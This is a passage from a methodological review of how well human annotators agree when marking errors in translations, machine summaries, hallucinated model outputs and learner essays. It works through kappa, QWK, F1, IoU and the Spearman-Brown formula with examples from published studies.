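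Their clause annotators were also unusually capable. In a trial of the screening test, crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk identified only 62% of clauses correctly (kappa 0.15), while freelancers with professional writing experience identified 90% correctly (kappa 0.71). The crowd workers already had good approval ratings, so ordinary checks on past performance weren't enough to find capable annotators.

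In another test, annotators judged 50 clauses with planted errors and 50 without. Unaided, they were right 93% of the time and had a kappa of 0.71. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source didn't improve accuracy, and kappa was slightly lower, at 0.63 or 0.64. Most of the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had needed to read the whole source anyway.

Well-chosen people therefore seem able to label clauses fairly consistently. But as with any units fixed in advance, two annotators who reject the same clause for different reasons will appear to agree.

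Several newer studies report even higher agreement when annotators are given the location or when agreement on location isn't measured. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared texts edited to contain a hallucination with the originals, so the edit showed them where to look. Kappa for whether there was a hallucination, and of which type, ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. In *LongNovel* (2026), two researchers in language processing labelled hallucinations in summaries of Chinese novels. Their kappas ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 for different types of hallucination, but didn't measure agreement on location.

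In *PerHalluEval* (2025), three people labelled Persian summaries as hallucinated or factual. Their agreement was 0.91 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high when nearly every item gets the same label. Here, at least two of the three people called 3,917 of the 4,000 summaries hallucinated. The result shows that they could recognise summaries written to be wrong, but it is weak evidence of how well they would agree on an ordinary mix of hallucinated and factual ones.

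### Turning marks into one label per summary

Bao and colleagues asked eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, to mark spans in summaries written by ten language models. They measured agreement on whole summaries rather than on the spans. Most of the source passages were about 100 to 400 words long. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so the errors were harder to judge than usual.

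Annotators labelled each span as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". A benign hallucination is clearly not in the source, but a reader would accept it because it is true or follows from common sense. A questionable one is one that people could reasonably classify either way. To calculate alpha, Bao and colleagues kept only the worst label each annotator had used in a summary. Unwanted was the worst, then questionable, then benign, and a summary without marks counted as "consistent".

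| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.58 |

The first figure is above the usual 0.667 threshold but covers only the clear cases. Including the questionable ones lowers alpha to 0.58. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that borderline hallucinations are highly subjective, which is why they created separate labels for them. Making annotators choose between "hallucinated" and "consistent" would only have hidden their doubts.

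None of the three figures measures agreement on location, because they compare only the worst label each person gave a summary. If Ines marks "1932" as unwanted and Paul marks "1934" as unwanted, they count as agreeing perfectly. The method can also exaggerate disagreement. If both mark the same five benign additions and Paul also marks one unwanted error, their labels for the summary are completely different, although five of the six marks match.

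The annotators had also discussed their disagreements before Bao and colleagues calculated these figures. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The second round raised it considerably, even though the researchers encouraged annotators to stand by any judgment they were confident about. Bao and colleagues attribute the poor first round to hallucinations that even experienced people miss. If they are right, the discussion probably made the labels more accurate. But for the reason Krippendorff gives, the final figures can't be used to predict how well two new annotators would agree when working alone.

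People can disagree about whether a text contains a hallucination even when they don't have to locate it. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each short output from a language system. Many of the votes were not close to unanimous, especially for outputs that were supposed to paraphrase a sentence.

### Why an early study found high agreement on words

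Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found much better agreement on marked words than any of the translation studies. They used 500 BBC news articles, each with four machine summaries and one by a journalist. Three annotators marked the words in every summary that were unfaithful to the article, and labelled each marked span as intrinsic (it misrepresented something in the article) or extrinsic (it added something that wasn't in the article). Fleiss's kappa, calculated on individual words with the labels "faithful", "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the five sets of summaries.

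The professional translators in Lommel and colleagues' study averaged only 0.30 on a broadly similar measure, although they also had short texts and training. Part of the difference is explained by their having more types of error to choose from. The summaries were also unusually easy to mark.

Each summary was a single sentence, so annotators had little text in which to miss an error. Maynez and colleagues chose short summaries partly because they are easier to annotate. The annotators had also taken part in two pilot studies. The instructions told them to ignore every aspect of quality other than faithfulness to the source, so they had no reason to mark wording they disliked, such as "very unique".

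The errors were large too. The average marked span was six to eight words, depending on the system. For one of the weaker systems, each annotator marked about eight words per summary as extrinsic, in sentences of typically about twenty-four words. Some of the errors would have been obvious to anyone who had read the article. For example, one summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", but the article was about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative whom his party had just chosen as its candidate.

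Small disagreements about boundaries also lower word F1 less when the marks are long. If one annotator marks eight words and another marks seven of them, word F1 is 0.93. If one marks two words and the other marks one of them, it is 0.67.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) suggests that training mattered as well. It asked crowd workers whether single summary sentences from two news collections were faithful to the article. For the collection whose summaries reused more of the article's wording, between 76% and 95% of workers on average chose the majority answer, depending on the summarization system. For one-sentence BBC summaries, from the same collection that Maynez and colleagues used, the figure was 70% to 72%. With two possible answers, it can't be below 50%. Durmus and colleagues infer that people find errors harder to catch when a summary is more heavily reworded. The 95% should be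 read with some caution, because workers judged nearly all of that system's sentences faithful, which left little room for disagreement. Still, untrained workers seem to have found the BBC summaries difficult even without having to mark any words, while trained annotators agreed well on which words to mark.

All these summaries came from systems that are now obsolete. Current language models seldom make errors as obvious as inventing a politician, and an annotator checking their work is more likely to be looking for one overstated claim in several accurate paragraphs. Trained annotators reached kappas of about 0.7 when errors were frequent and obvious, but there's no reason to expect the same agreement on a good modern summary.

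Maynez and colleagues also had their annotators judge whether each unfaithful summary was true, using the article and the web. Agreement was clearly higher on these judgments (kappa between 0.88 and 0.91) than on the marked words. This is only a rough comparison between judging a text and locating its errors, because truth and faithfulness are different questions, but the same pattern has appeared in newer data.

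### Newer collections of marked hallucinations

RAGTruth, a collection of language model answers based on supplied documents, allows a closer comparison because agreement on whole answers and on spans was measured with the same task and texts. According to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), two annotators labelled each answer and were consistent 91.8% of the time on whole answers, but 78.8% on spans. Neither percentage is corrected for chance, so the 13-point gap can't show exactly how much harder it is to agree on an error's location.

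*When Models Lie, We Learn* also introduced a collection called PsiloQA, in which a language model did the marking. To check its work, people marked hallucinations in 100 of the English answers. The average intersection over union between them was 76.8%. This measure, usually shortened to IoU, is the number of characters that both people marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

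IoU = characters marked by both / characters marked by either

For any one pair of annotations, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.768 corresponds to a character F1 of about 0.87. This is roughly twice the best character F1 from the large translation studies. Ines and Paul's marks on the leaflet have an IoU of 1/7, or 0.14, counted in words rather than characters. The PsiloQA answers are short, averaging around 380 characters, and annotators had a passage to check them against.

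*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that seven language models had written from memory. Two annotators independently marked 100 of these answers against the relevant Wikipedia article. They agreed on about 80% of characters, with a character-level Cohen's kappa of 0.58. These figures imply that each annotator marked roughly two fifths of the text, which would make character F1 about 0.75.

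That F1 is high for a difficult task, but the annotators marked so much of the text that chance alone would produce an F1 of about 0.40. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is a less impressive 0.58.

Rykov and colleagues describe their answers as long, averaging 5,682 characters, which would be several paragraphs. But they also report dividing 1,995 answers from the same collection into only 5,474 sentences, fewer than three per answer. The two figures can hardly both be right for ordinary prose, so it isn't clear that their study is evidence about long texts.

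Disagreement was greater in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in detecting hallucinated spans in 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in the competition, explains how the organisers combined the annotators' marks. One version of the answer key includes only text that more than half of the annotators marked, and the organisers scored entries against it with the IoU formula above, as *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) sets out. (A second version keeps the degree of disagreement.)

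A majority rule works well when annotators disagree because someone has missed an error or marked an extra word, but badly when an error has several possible locations. Without the parish records, one annotator could mark "1932" in the leaflet, another "1934" and a third "before". No word would have a majority, so the answer key would show no error there, even though all three had seen that the dates conflict.

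Annotators sometimes disagree about spans because they disagree about whether there is an error at all. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of hallucinations in texts about images, separately measures whether annotators agree that a text contains a hallucination, what type it is, and which words to mark. Agreement at one of these levels was higher in cases where annotators already agreed at another.

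### Exact and relaxed matches

In *MisSpans*, the study of fake news, annotators compared each fake story with a real one and could use only the real story to decide what was false, so they were in effect checking faithfulness to a source. The researchers asked them to mark the shortest span that clearly showed each piece of misinformation.

| Stories compared | Exact-match F1 | Any-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
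| 30 stories at the end of training | 0.755 | 0.854 |
| 30 stories from the final collection | 0.703 | 0.846 |

An exact-match F1 above 0.7 is very good for freely chosen spans. Magdy and colleagues' annotators, who also did well, reached 0.44 on translations. The difference between the columns, 0.10 to 0.14, is roughly the disagreement about where marks begin and end. The remaining 0.15 comes from cases where one person's mark didn't overlap any of the other's.

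Agreement was high partly because the two annotators were experts in language analysis who had marked the same 30 stories over several rounds, discussing their differences and revising the guidelines. They also worked one sentence at a time with the real story beside them. Some fake stories were deliberate rewrites of the real ones, so the annotators could often compare them detail by detail.

Even so, one kind of disagreement remained after the training. Suppose "The mayor praised the engineer on Monday" in a real story becomes "The bishop sued the builder on Friday" in the fake one. One annotator might mark four altered details, while the other might mark the whole sentence as a new, invented claim. According to *MisSpans*, both choices can often be justified. For the second set of 30 stories, the researchers reviewed such cases and used the separate marks if both versions were valid. They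 calculated agreement afterwards, so the second row of the table overstates how well the annotators agreed when working alone.

### How many of the marks were correct

Most of these studies compare annotators with each other. Two went further and checked whether the marks themselves were right.

Kasner and colleagues had crowd workers mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that language models had generated from data. The workers could check every statement against the data. The researchers asked them to mark the whole fact instead of a single word, which is the opposite of the rule in *MisSpans*, and their marks averaged about 50 characters.

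Kasner and colleagues gave prospective workers a qualification test, which 50 of 230 passed. Workers passed if their marks on five texts matched the researchers' own with an F1 above 0.5. This was a demanding standard, because when seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their average F1 with each other was only 0.444 (gamma was 0.399).

The researchers then reviewed 108 of the marks that qualified workers had made.

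| Reviewers' verdict | Number of marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Only 45% of the marks were fully correct, but this figure doesn't measure location alone, because a mark also had to have the right category. The 17 marks in the wrong category still pointed to real problems. Counting those and the partly correct marks, about 65% of the marks would have shown an editor where something needed attention, while 29% were plainly wrong.

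Only one reviewer checked each mark, although the reviewers discussed unclear cases. They came from a team whose own marks didn't match closely. Another team might have accepted some of the 31 marks or rejected some of the 49. The review also covers only marks that workers made, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied one- or two-line hotel highlights that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Each of the 124 crowd workers marked errors in ten highlights, two of which the researchers had chosen as attention checks. One check described a Dubai hotel as having a view across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, despite a bonus for doing so and three pilot studies to improve the instructions.

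Experts at the travel company trivago then examined 60 of the marks and found no error in 32. Of the other 28, they thought only two were serious enough to make a customer ask for compensation or damage the company's reputation.

Agreement between workers was correspondingly low. F1 was between 0.28 and 0.34 when marks only had to overlap, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the error type also had to match. The analysis seems to have included everyone's marks, since 124 workers reading eight highlights each is exactly enough to cover all 496 highlights twice. The figures therefore come mostly from workers who had failed the checks, and careful annotators would presumably agree more. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers aren't suitable for tasks that combine long inputs with potentially subjective judgments.

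The workers' main fault was marking too much, particularly when the hotel description was long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a statement in the description marked it as an error. Yet agreement on overlapping marks was slightly higher for the longer descriptions (0.34) than for the shorter ones (0.28). The difference is small and may have other causes, but the researchers' explanation could account for it, because two hurried workers may both miss a fact deep in a long description and mark the same accurate statement as false.

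## Agreement in essay marking

If two teachers disagree about a phrase in an essay, they have only their knowledge of the language and their guess at what the student meant. Unlike a translation or a summary, an essay has no source text to check against.

### Grading whole essays

Readers usually choose a holistic grade using a rubric that describes a typical essay at each level. In analytic scoring, they give separate grades for qualities such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation. Students learn more from analytic grades, but each is still a judgment of the whole essay, so two readers who both give 3 out of 6 for grammar may be thinking of different sentences.

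A common measure of agreement on essay grades is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Like Krippendorff's alpha for scores, it squares each difference:

QWK = 1 − (observed average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

Pairing every grade from one reader with every grade from the other, as if the essays had been shuffled, gives the difference expected by chance. Alpha is very similar, but it pools both readers' grades before calculating that difference.

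Suppose Ines grades six essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and gives them 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The table compares her grades with three sets Paul might give the same essays.

| Paul's grades | Ordinary kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | −0.29 | 0.65 |

In the first row, Ines and Paul differ by one point on two essays. Their average squared difference is 2/6 = 0.33, compared with 2.17 expected by chance. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.33/2.17 = 0.85. Ordinary kappa is much lower because it treats a one-point difference the same as a larger one.

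The second row changes only the last grade, but that single three-point disagreement lowers QWK to 0.15. Exam boards often send an essay to a third reader if the first two differ by more than one point. If the third reader gives this essay 5, and that grade replaces Paul's 2, QWK goes back up to 0.85. The student probably gets a fairer grade, but the new QWK no longer measures how well two readers agree when they work alone. A reported QWK is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers calculated it before or after resolving disagreements.

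In the third row, Paul ranks the essays exactly as Ines does but always gives one point more. Training can correct this by having readers practise on sample essays with agreed grades until they have much the same idea of what deserves a 3 or a 4. If training made Paul one point stricter, QWK would rise from 0.65 to 1, although his ranking of the essays would stay the same.

The QWK between two readers also tends to understate how well either reader's grades reflect the quality of the essays. Uto (2026) makes this point in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, showing that an ideal automatic grader could score higher than the agreement between two people, which researchers often use as the standard for such graders. The argument uses classical test theory, which treats every grade as a true score plus a random error. The difference between two people's grades includes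 both of their errors, while the difference between one person's grade and the true score includes only that person's error.

As a simplified example, suppose that real differences between essays account for 75% of the variance in each reader's grades, and that the readers are equally strict. Their QWK with each other will be about 0.75, but a grader who always gave the true score would have a QWK of 2 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.86 with either reader. Two pairs of readers who each averaged their grades would also agree at about 0.86. Averaging therefore makes grades more reliable, but there is no obvious way to average two readers' marks when one marks "1932" as the error and the other marks "1934".

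### Marking every error

Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu (2013), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English*, measured agreement on individual errors while preparing NUCLE, a collection of essays by students at the National University of Singapore. Three of the university's English instructors marked a sample of essays, with two working independently on each. The researchers discarded four essays that were too poor to correct and compared the marking on the other 96.

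The instructors could select any stretch of text but were asked to select the shortest one that needed to change. For each selection, they chose one of 27 error categories and typed a correction, so the researchers had the target hypothesis behind every mark.

Dahlmeier and colleagues used the corrections to remove differences in the marks that made no difference to the corrected text.

1. If an instructor had marked part of a word, they extended the mark to the whole word.
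2. They removed any words at the start or end of a mark that the correction left unchanged. One instructor might correct "conduct survey" by changing "conduct" to "conduct a", and another by changing "survey" to "a survey". After this step, both have simply inserted "a".
3. They split marks on several words into marks on single words.

They then calculated Cohen's kappa for three questions. The figures for type and correction cover only words that both instructors had marked.

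| Instructors | Is this word wrong? | Same type of error? | Same type and correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| A and C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Because errors are rare, an average kappa of 0.39 means that a second instructor would mark only about four in ten of the words that the first had marked. Differences in where the instructors started and ended each mark can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers had already removed most of those differences. Lommel and colleagues' translators averaged a kappa of 0.30, but their boundary differences had not been removed.

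Dahlmeier and colleagues conclude that the instructors found it harder to agree on whether a word was wrong than on the type of error or the correction. But the researchers compared error types and corrections only for words that both instructors had marked, which probably included the most obvious errors. Suppose two instructors each mark ten words, have four in common, and correct two of those four in the same way. They agree on half of the corrections compared, but a student would get the same advice from both on only two of the ten words each instructor marked.

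Ten instructors marked the 1,414 essays in the full NUCLE collection, but the budget allowed only one instructor per essay. The pilot study suggests that a second instructor would have marked each essay quite differently.

### Ten people correcting the same essays

In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) asked ten native speakers of British English to correct the same 50 essays, which averaged about 600 words. Many of the annotators had experience in teaching English, proofreading or linguistics. They used the same software as the NUCLE instructors and, like them, marked the shortest possible stretch of text for each error, gave a correction and chose a category.

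The most active annotator made 5,560 corrections and the least active made 2,391, or about 111 and 48 per essay. Even if the most active annotator had made every correction that the least active made, this difference would limit their agreement to an F1 of 2 × 2,391 / (5,560 + 2,391) = 0.60.

The ten corrected versions of one sentence were all different. The table shows what the annotators did with three of its phrases.

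| Student's phrase | Changed it | Left it alone | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To put it in the nutshell" | 9 | 1 | "To put it in a nutshell", "In a nutshell", "In summary" |
| "have the obligation" | 6 | 4 | "have an obligation", "be obliged", "be obligated" |
| "testing result" | 5 | 5 | "test results", "testing results", "test result" |

Nearly all the annotators saw a problem with the first phrase, but they disagreed, mainly about how much of it to rewrite and therefore where the error began and ended. Half of them saw no error in "testing result". That phrase is not plainly ungrammatical, and Bryant and Ng suggest that people's tolerance for awkward wording varies along a continuum. They also point out that someone working through so much text may miss an error.

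The poster for *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* shows an example in which the location also varies. A student wrote "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today". Of the first nine annotators, one deleted "vital", two deleted "important", two changed "vital" to "vitally", one inserted "and" between the adjectives and one inserted a comma there. The other two left both words alone. Seven annotators saw the same problem, but their corrections located it in the first word, the second word or the gap between them.

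Bryant and Ng measured agreement by comparing each annotator's corrections with those of one or more other annotators. They scored it from 0 to 100 using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall. When there were several other annotators, the scoring program used the corrections of whichever one gave the best result for each sentence.

| Colleagues available for comparison | Average F0.5 |
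|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 67.3 |
| 9 | 72.6 |

Bryant and Ng argue that ordinary agreement figures are misleading for this task because two people can correct a sentence differently and both be right. The rise from 45.9 to 72.6 supports them, since many corrections that one colleague didn't make were made by another. But shared mistakes can also raise the score, because an annotator who overlooks an error loses nothing on that sentence if any of the nine colleagues overlooked it too and made the same other corrections. The figures therefore don't show how much of the original disagreement was between equally good corrections.

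Agreement depended strongly on the kind of error. When each annotator was compared with nine colleagues, F0.5 was just under 90 for noun number and for subject–verb agreement. Bryant and Ng attribute this to the small number of possible corrections, since fixing either usually means adding or removing an "s". Scores were much lower for word choice, word order and linking words, which people can correct in many ways. Annotators also differed less in how many of the simpler errors they corrected. Their totals ranged from 95 to 162 for subject–verb agreement, but from 331 to 879 for articles and similar words.

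Neither Bryant and Ng nor Dahlmeier and colleagues report grades for their essays, so their results can't show how much better the same people would have agreed on a grade. Bryant and Ng also chose essays of similar quality, so even small grading errors would be large compared with the real differences between the essays, which would keep QWK low.

### When the location is already given

*Native Judgments of Non-Native Usage* (Tetreault and Chodorow, 2008) tested agreement between annotators who judged words already picked out for them, so they couldn't disagree about where to look. Two native speakers read sentences from student essays, each with a preposition highlighted and the previous sentence shown. They decided whether the preposition was correct, wrong or unnecessary, and supplied a better one if it was wrong. Both had practised on 2,000 examples, and the researchers had refined the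 instructions during that practice.

The raters judged the same 1,800 prepositions. The researchers left out cases with a spelling or grammar error nearby, which made the preposition hard to judge, and compared the raters' judgments on the remaining 1,336.

| | Rater 2: error | Rater 2: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: error | 60 | 26 |
| Rater 1: correct | 37 | 1,213 |

The raters agreed on 95% of cases, including the type of error, but mostly because they both accepted so many prepositions. Kappa was 0.63. Rater 1 rejected 86 prepositions and Rater 2 rejected 97, but they both rejected only 60 of the same ones, which gives an F1 for errors of 0.66 (120/183). They agreed on whether the preposition was "wrong" or "unnecessary" in 59 of those 60 cases.

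Even when the location was given, one trained rater rejected about a third of the errors the other found. Kappa was well above the 0.39 for NUCLE. The highlighted words may explain this, but so may the fact that Tetreault and Chodorow's raters had more training and judged only one kind of error.

Other studies of narrow tasks report similar kappas. *Inter-rater reliability testing of article error* (2013) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 for judgments of whether learners had used articles correctly. Dahlmeier and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lee and others in which kappa for article and noun-number errors was 0.55 when annotators saw one sentence and 0.60 when they also saw the five sentences before it. The extra context raised agreement slightly, perhaps because the choice between "a" and "the" often depends on what the writer has already mentioned.

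Tetreault and Chodorow also tested whether people would choose the same preposition in good English. They removed one preposition from each of 200 encyclopedia sentences and asked two native speakers to fill the gaps. The two chose the same word 76% of the time. When a speaker's choice differed from the original, both words fitted the sentence. People can therefore disagree on how to correct a preposition even when nobody has made a mistake.

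### Checking someone else's corrections

In *Annotating ESL Errors*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2010) asked annotators to judge whole sentences instead of words. Three native speakers of North American English corrected sentences from learners' essays, with the rest of the essay in view. The researchers then took 100 corrected sentences from each annotator, mixed them with new sentences and gave them to the other two. If a reviewer changed anything except punctuation, the sentence counted as still incorrect.

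The number of sentences that both reviewers changed, in the third column, follows from the other published figures.

| First corrected by | Changed by each reviewer | Changed by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2: 63, Annotator 3: 41 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Annotator 2 | Annotator 1: 21, Annotator 3: 27 | 13 | 0.40 |
| Annotator 3 | Annotator 1: 17, Annotator 2: 53 | 15 | 0.23 |

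On average, the reviewers changed 37% of the sentences a colleague had corrected. The paper's text gives 40.8%, which doesn't match its table. Rozovskaya and Roth attribute the low kappas to the difficulty of the task and to differences in what native speakers find acceptable.

The third row suggests that these differences come mainly from how much people will tolerate. Annotator 2 changed 15 of the 17 sentences that Annotator 1 changed, and 38 others. The two agreed on 60 of the 100 sentences, and could have agreed on at most 64 given how many each changed. They disagreed little about which sentences were worst, but Annotator 2 set a much higher standard.

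These kappas for sentences are lower than NUCLE's average for single words, or about the same. One reason they aren't higher is that a colleague had already removed the clearest errors, so the reviewers were mostly judging borderline cases. Another is that people can disagree about several features of a sentence. Rozovskaya and Roth suppose that two people have a one-in-four chance of disagreeing about any one feature. With two independent features, the chance that they disagree about at least one is 1 − (3/4)² = 44%, and with four it is 68%. This problem would be worse for a yes-or-no judgment of whether a whole essay is correct. It is smaller for a grade because readers can disagree about many small things and still give grades within a point of each other.

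### Accepting a span and finding one

Rozovskaya and Roth's reviewers had to look for errors that a colleague had missed. Approving spans that are already marked is easier. *METC* (Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk, 2026) used this easier task to test a system that compares a sentence with its corrected version, divides the changes into separate edits and labels each with an error type. Twelve professional annotators were given English sentences with their corrections, along with edits from this system, from two other systems or from the human annotators of an existing collection. The professionals rated both the span and the label of each edit as good, acceptable or bad, without knowing where the edits came from.

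Raters judged 91% to 94% of the English spans to be good, whichever source the edits came from. In a smaller German study, the range was 97% to 100%. Matiddi and colleagues don't report how often two people gave a span the same rating, but that figure would be of little use, because two people who each approved 92% of spans at random would still both approve about 85% of them.

These approval rates don't mean that people would have marked the same spans themselves. The professionals could see the corrected sentence, so they already knew what the correction was. Nobody asked them whether it was necessary or whether the sentence contained other errors, and the NUCLE instructors disagreed on both questions.

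Other results in the same study show that people evidently approve edit boundaries they might not have chosen themselves. Matiddi and colleagues compared METC's edits with those of two human annotators, using each annotator's own corrected sentences. F0.5 was 0.87 and 0.85 when edits only had to overlap, but 0.62 and 0.65 when the spans had to be identical. METC and the annotator were describing the same changes, so the drop comes from how they divided them into edits. For example, if a correction replaces a quotation mark and capitalises the word next to it, one person may record one edit and another may record two. Although many of the boundaries didn't match, the professionals approved 91% of METC's spans and 94% of the human annotators'.

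The professionals were less consistent about labels. Two of them gave a label the same rating 65% of the time in English and 64% in German. In the English study they rated about 70% of labels good, 22% acceptable and 8% bad, so they would agree about 54% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.24. They only had to judge whether a description such as "problem with a preposition" suited an edit, so people can disagree often even on a simple question about a known error.

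### Faults in an argument

Grammatical errors usually take up a few words, but weaknesses in an argument can run through a paragraph, so their boundaries are much less definite. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* covers both kinds of fault in the related work sections of research papers. The full collection has 137 documents and 395 marked spans. To measure agreement, four annotators marked the same ten documents after a pilot round on ten others.

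The table gives the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators, calculated on words, and an F1 based on overlapping spans.

| Fault | Usual extent | Kappa on words | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in the wrong format | One citation | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Claim without a citation | A phrase or sentence | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Unclear connection between cited works | Several sentences or a paragraph | 0.33 | 0.69 |
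| No link to the writer's own argument | A paragraph or more | 0.43 | 0.37 |

For unclear connections, F1 is much higher than kappa. The annotators apparently found many of the same passages but disagreed about how far those passages extended, as one would expect when the fault is a missing link between several sentences. The paper describes the boundaries of such faults as approximate.

For citation formats, the F1 of 0.49 is surprisingly low, because a kappa of 0.83 means that the annotators marked nearly the same words. This could happen if they agreed on a few long citations, which contain most of the marked words, but disagreed on several short ones. Neither figure is very secure. If the ten documents were typical of the collection, they contained about seven format errors and only three unclear connections, so one or two different decisions could change the results considerably.

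When a claim lacked a citation, annotators were supposed to mark only the relevant phrase if it made sense by itself, such as the name of a language model, and otherwise the full sentence. One sentence began "In contrast to most prior work" and cited nothing. Two annotators marked only those six words, while the other two marked the whole 21-word sentence. All four had found the same fault, but the word F1 between a short mark and a long one is only 2 × 6 / (6 + 21) = 0.44. The rule couldn't prevent this because annotators still had to decide whether the phrase made sense by itself. The short mark would show a student which words needed a citation, but the long mark might suggest that the paper's own findings needed one too.

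## Why overall scores can agree when the marks do not

Two people who mark different words in a text can still give it the same score, because a score doesn't record where the errors are. Averaging the scores of many texts usually raises agreement further, because some of the annotators' differences cancel out.

### A score has no location

MQM's weights, written as penalties, are −5 for a major error and −1 for a minor one. Suppose Ines and Paul had marked only the conflicting dates in the leaflet, each as a major error. Ines's mark on "1932" and Paul's on "1934" would each give −5, although the two marks share no words. A major error on any other word would also give −5, as would five minor errors anywhere in the text. Annotators who make the same marks with the same severities always get the same score, but so can annotators whose marks differ, so exact agreement on scores is at least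 as common as exact agreement on marks and severities.

People who choose a score themselves don't have to follow a formula, but they seem to weigh errors much as MQM's formula does. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that would best predict ESA annotators' scores from their own marks. In the best fit, a major error was worth 4.8 minor ones, close to MQM's 5. The prediction was still rough, since the number of major errors had a correlation of only −0.52 with the score.

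A direct score can also reflect problems that the annotator never marked, as ESA scores sometimes did when a translation contained random words. Two readers may agree that a paragraph reads badly before either has decided which words cause the problem.

### What averaging does

Suppose differences in quality between translations contribute 1 unit of variance to an annotator's segment scores, and the annotator's random errors contribute 3. The scores then have a reliability of 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and two such annotators' scores would also correlate at 0.25. Averaging 27 scores of equally good translations keeps the quality variance at 1 but divides the error variance by 27, which raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 3/27) = 0.90.

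The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the result for any number of scores:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one score and r_k is the reliability of an average of k scores. In the example, k = 27 and r = 0.25, so r_k = 27 × 0.25 / (1 + 26 × 0.25) = 6.75 / 7.5 = 0.90.

| Scores averaged | Reliability of the average |
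|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.90 |
| 81 | 0.96 |

The annotators are no more careful in the bottom rows of this table than in the top rows, and each of their scores is just as unreliable. Marks don't benefit in the same way, because a mark on the wrong word in one text can't cancel out a missing mark in another.

The formula also works for averages over several people. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) tested it on ratings of how similar pairs of words are. From two ratings per pair, the formula predicted the reliability of averages over as many as 13 people. Measuring that reliability directly took 26 ratings per pair.

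Translation data show the effect of averaging when the annotators, texts and marks stay the same. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) ranked translation systems by each annotator's MQM scores and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

| Basis of the rankings | English to German | English to Chinese |
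|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All the documents both annotators marked | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Riley and colleagues conclude that the English–Chinese annotators agreed more than the English–German annotators about the systems overall, but less about individual documents. Averaging over more text may explain part of this. Two English–Chinese annotators who worked on the same documents shared about 90 of them, while two English–German annotators shared about 26 on average, and those documents were shorter.

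These rankings have another advantage over individual scores because each annotator marked every system's translation of a document. A harsh annotator would lower all the systems' scores but might not change their order. Harshness probably matters in this data, since Riley and colleagues suspect that annotators often disagreed about whether an error was minor or major.

### When averaging doesn't help

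*The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) describes the formula's usual assumption that the scores being averaged are "parallel", or interchangeable measurements of the same thing. Drawing the scores at random from a large pool may be enough. Their errors also have to be independent. If an annotator dislikes the standard translation of a technical term and takes points off every time it appears, these errors will add up instead of cancelling.

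The formula can also overstate how reliably annotators rank systems if r partly reflects differences between segments. In the earlier example, all of the variance from quality came from differences between systems. Suppose instead that only 0.1 of that 1 unit did, and the other 0.9 came from some segments being hard for every system to translate. Two annotators would still agree at 0.25 on individual segments. But that difficulty is the same for every system, so it doesn't help to rank them, and an average of 27 segments would have a reliability of only 0.1 / (0.1 + 3/27) = 0.47. If the systems were equally good, the reliability would be 0 however many segments the annotators scored.

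Personal preferences don't average out over texts either. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses three annotators' ratings of several systems for generating emotional text. The annotators favoured different systems, and the variation from these preferences was larger than the variation between the systems' overall ratings (mean squares of 20.25 and 11.85). If the annotators had rated more texts, each would probably have become more certain that a different system was best.

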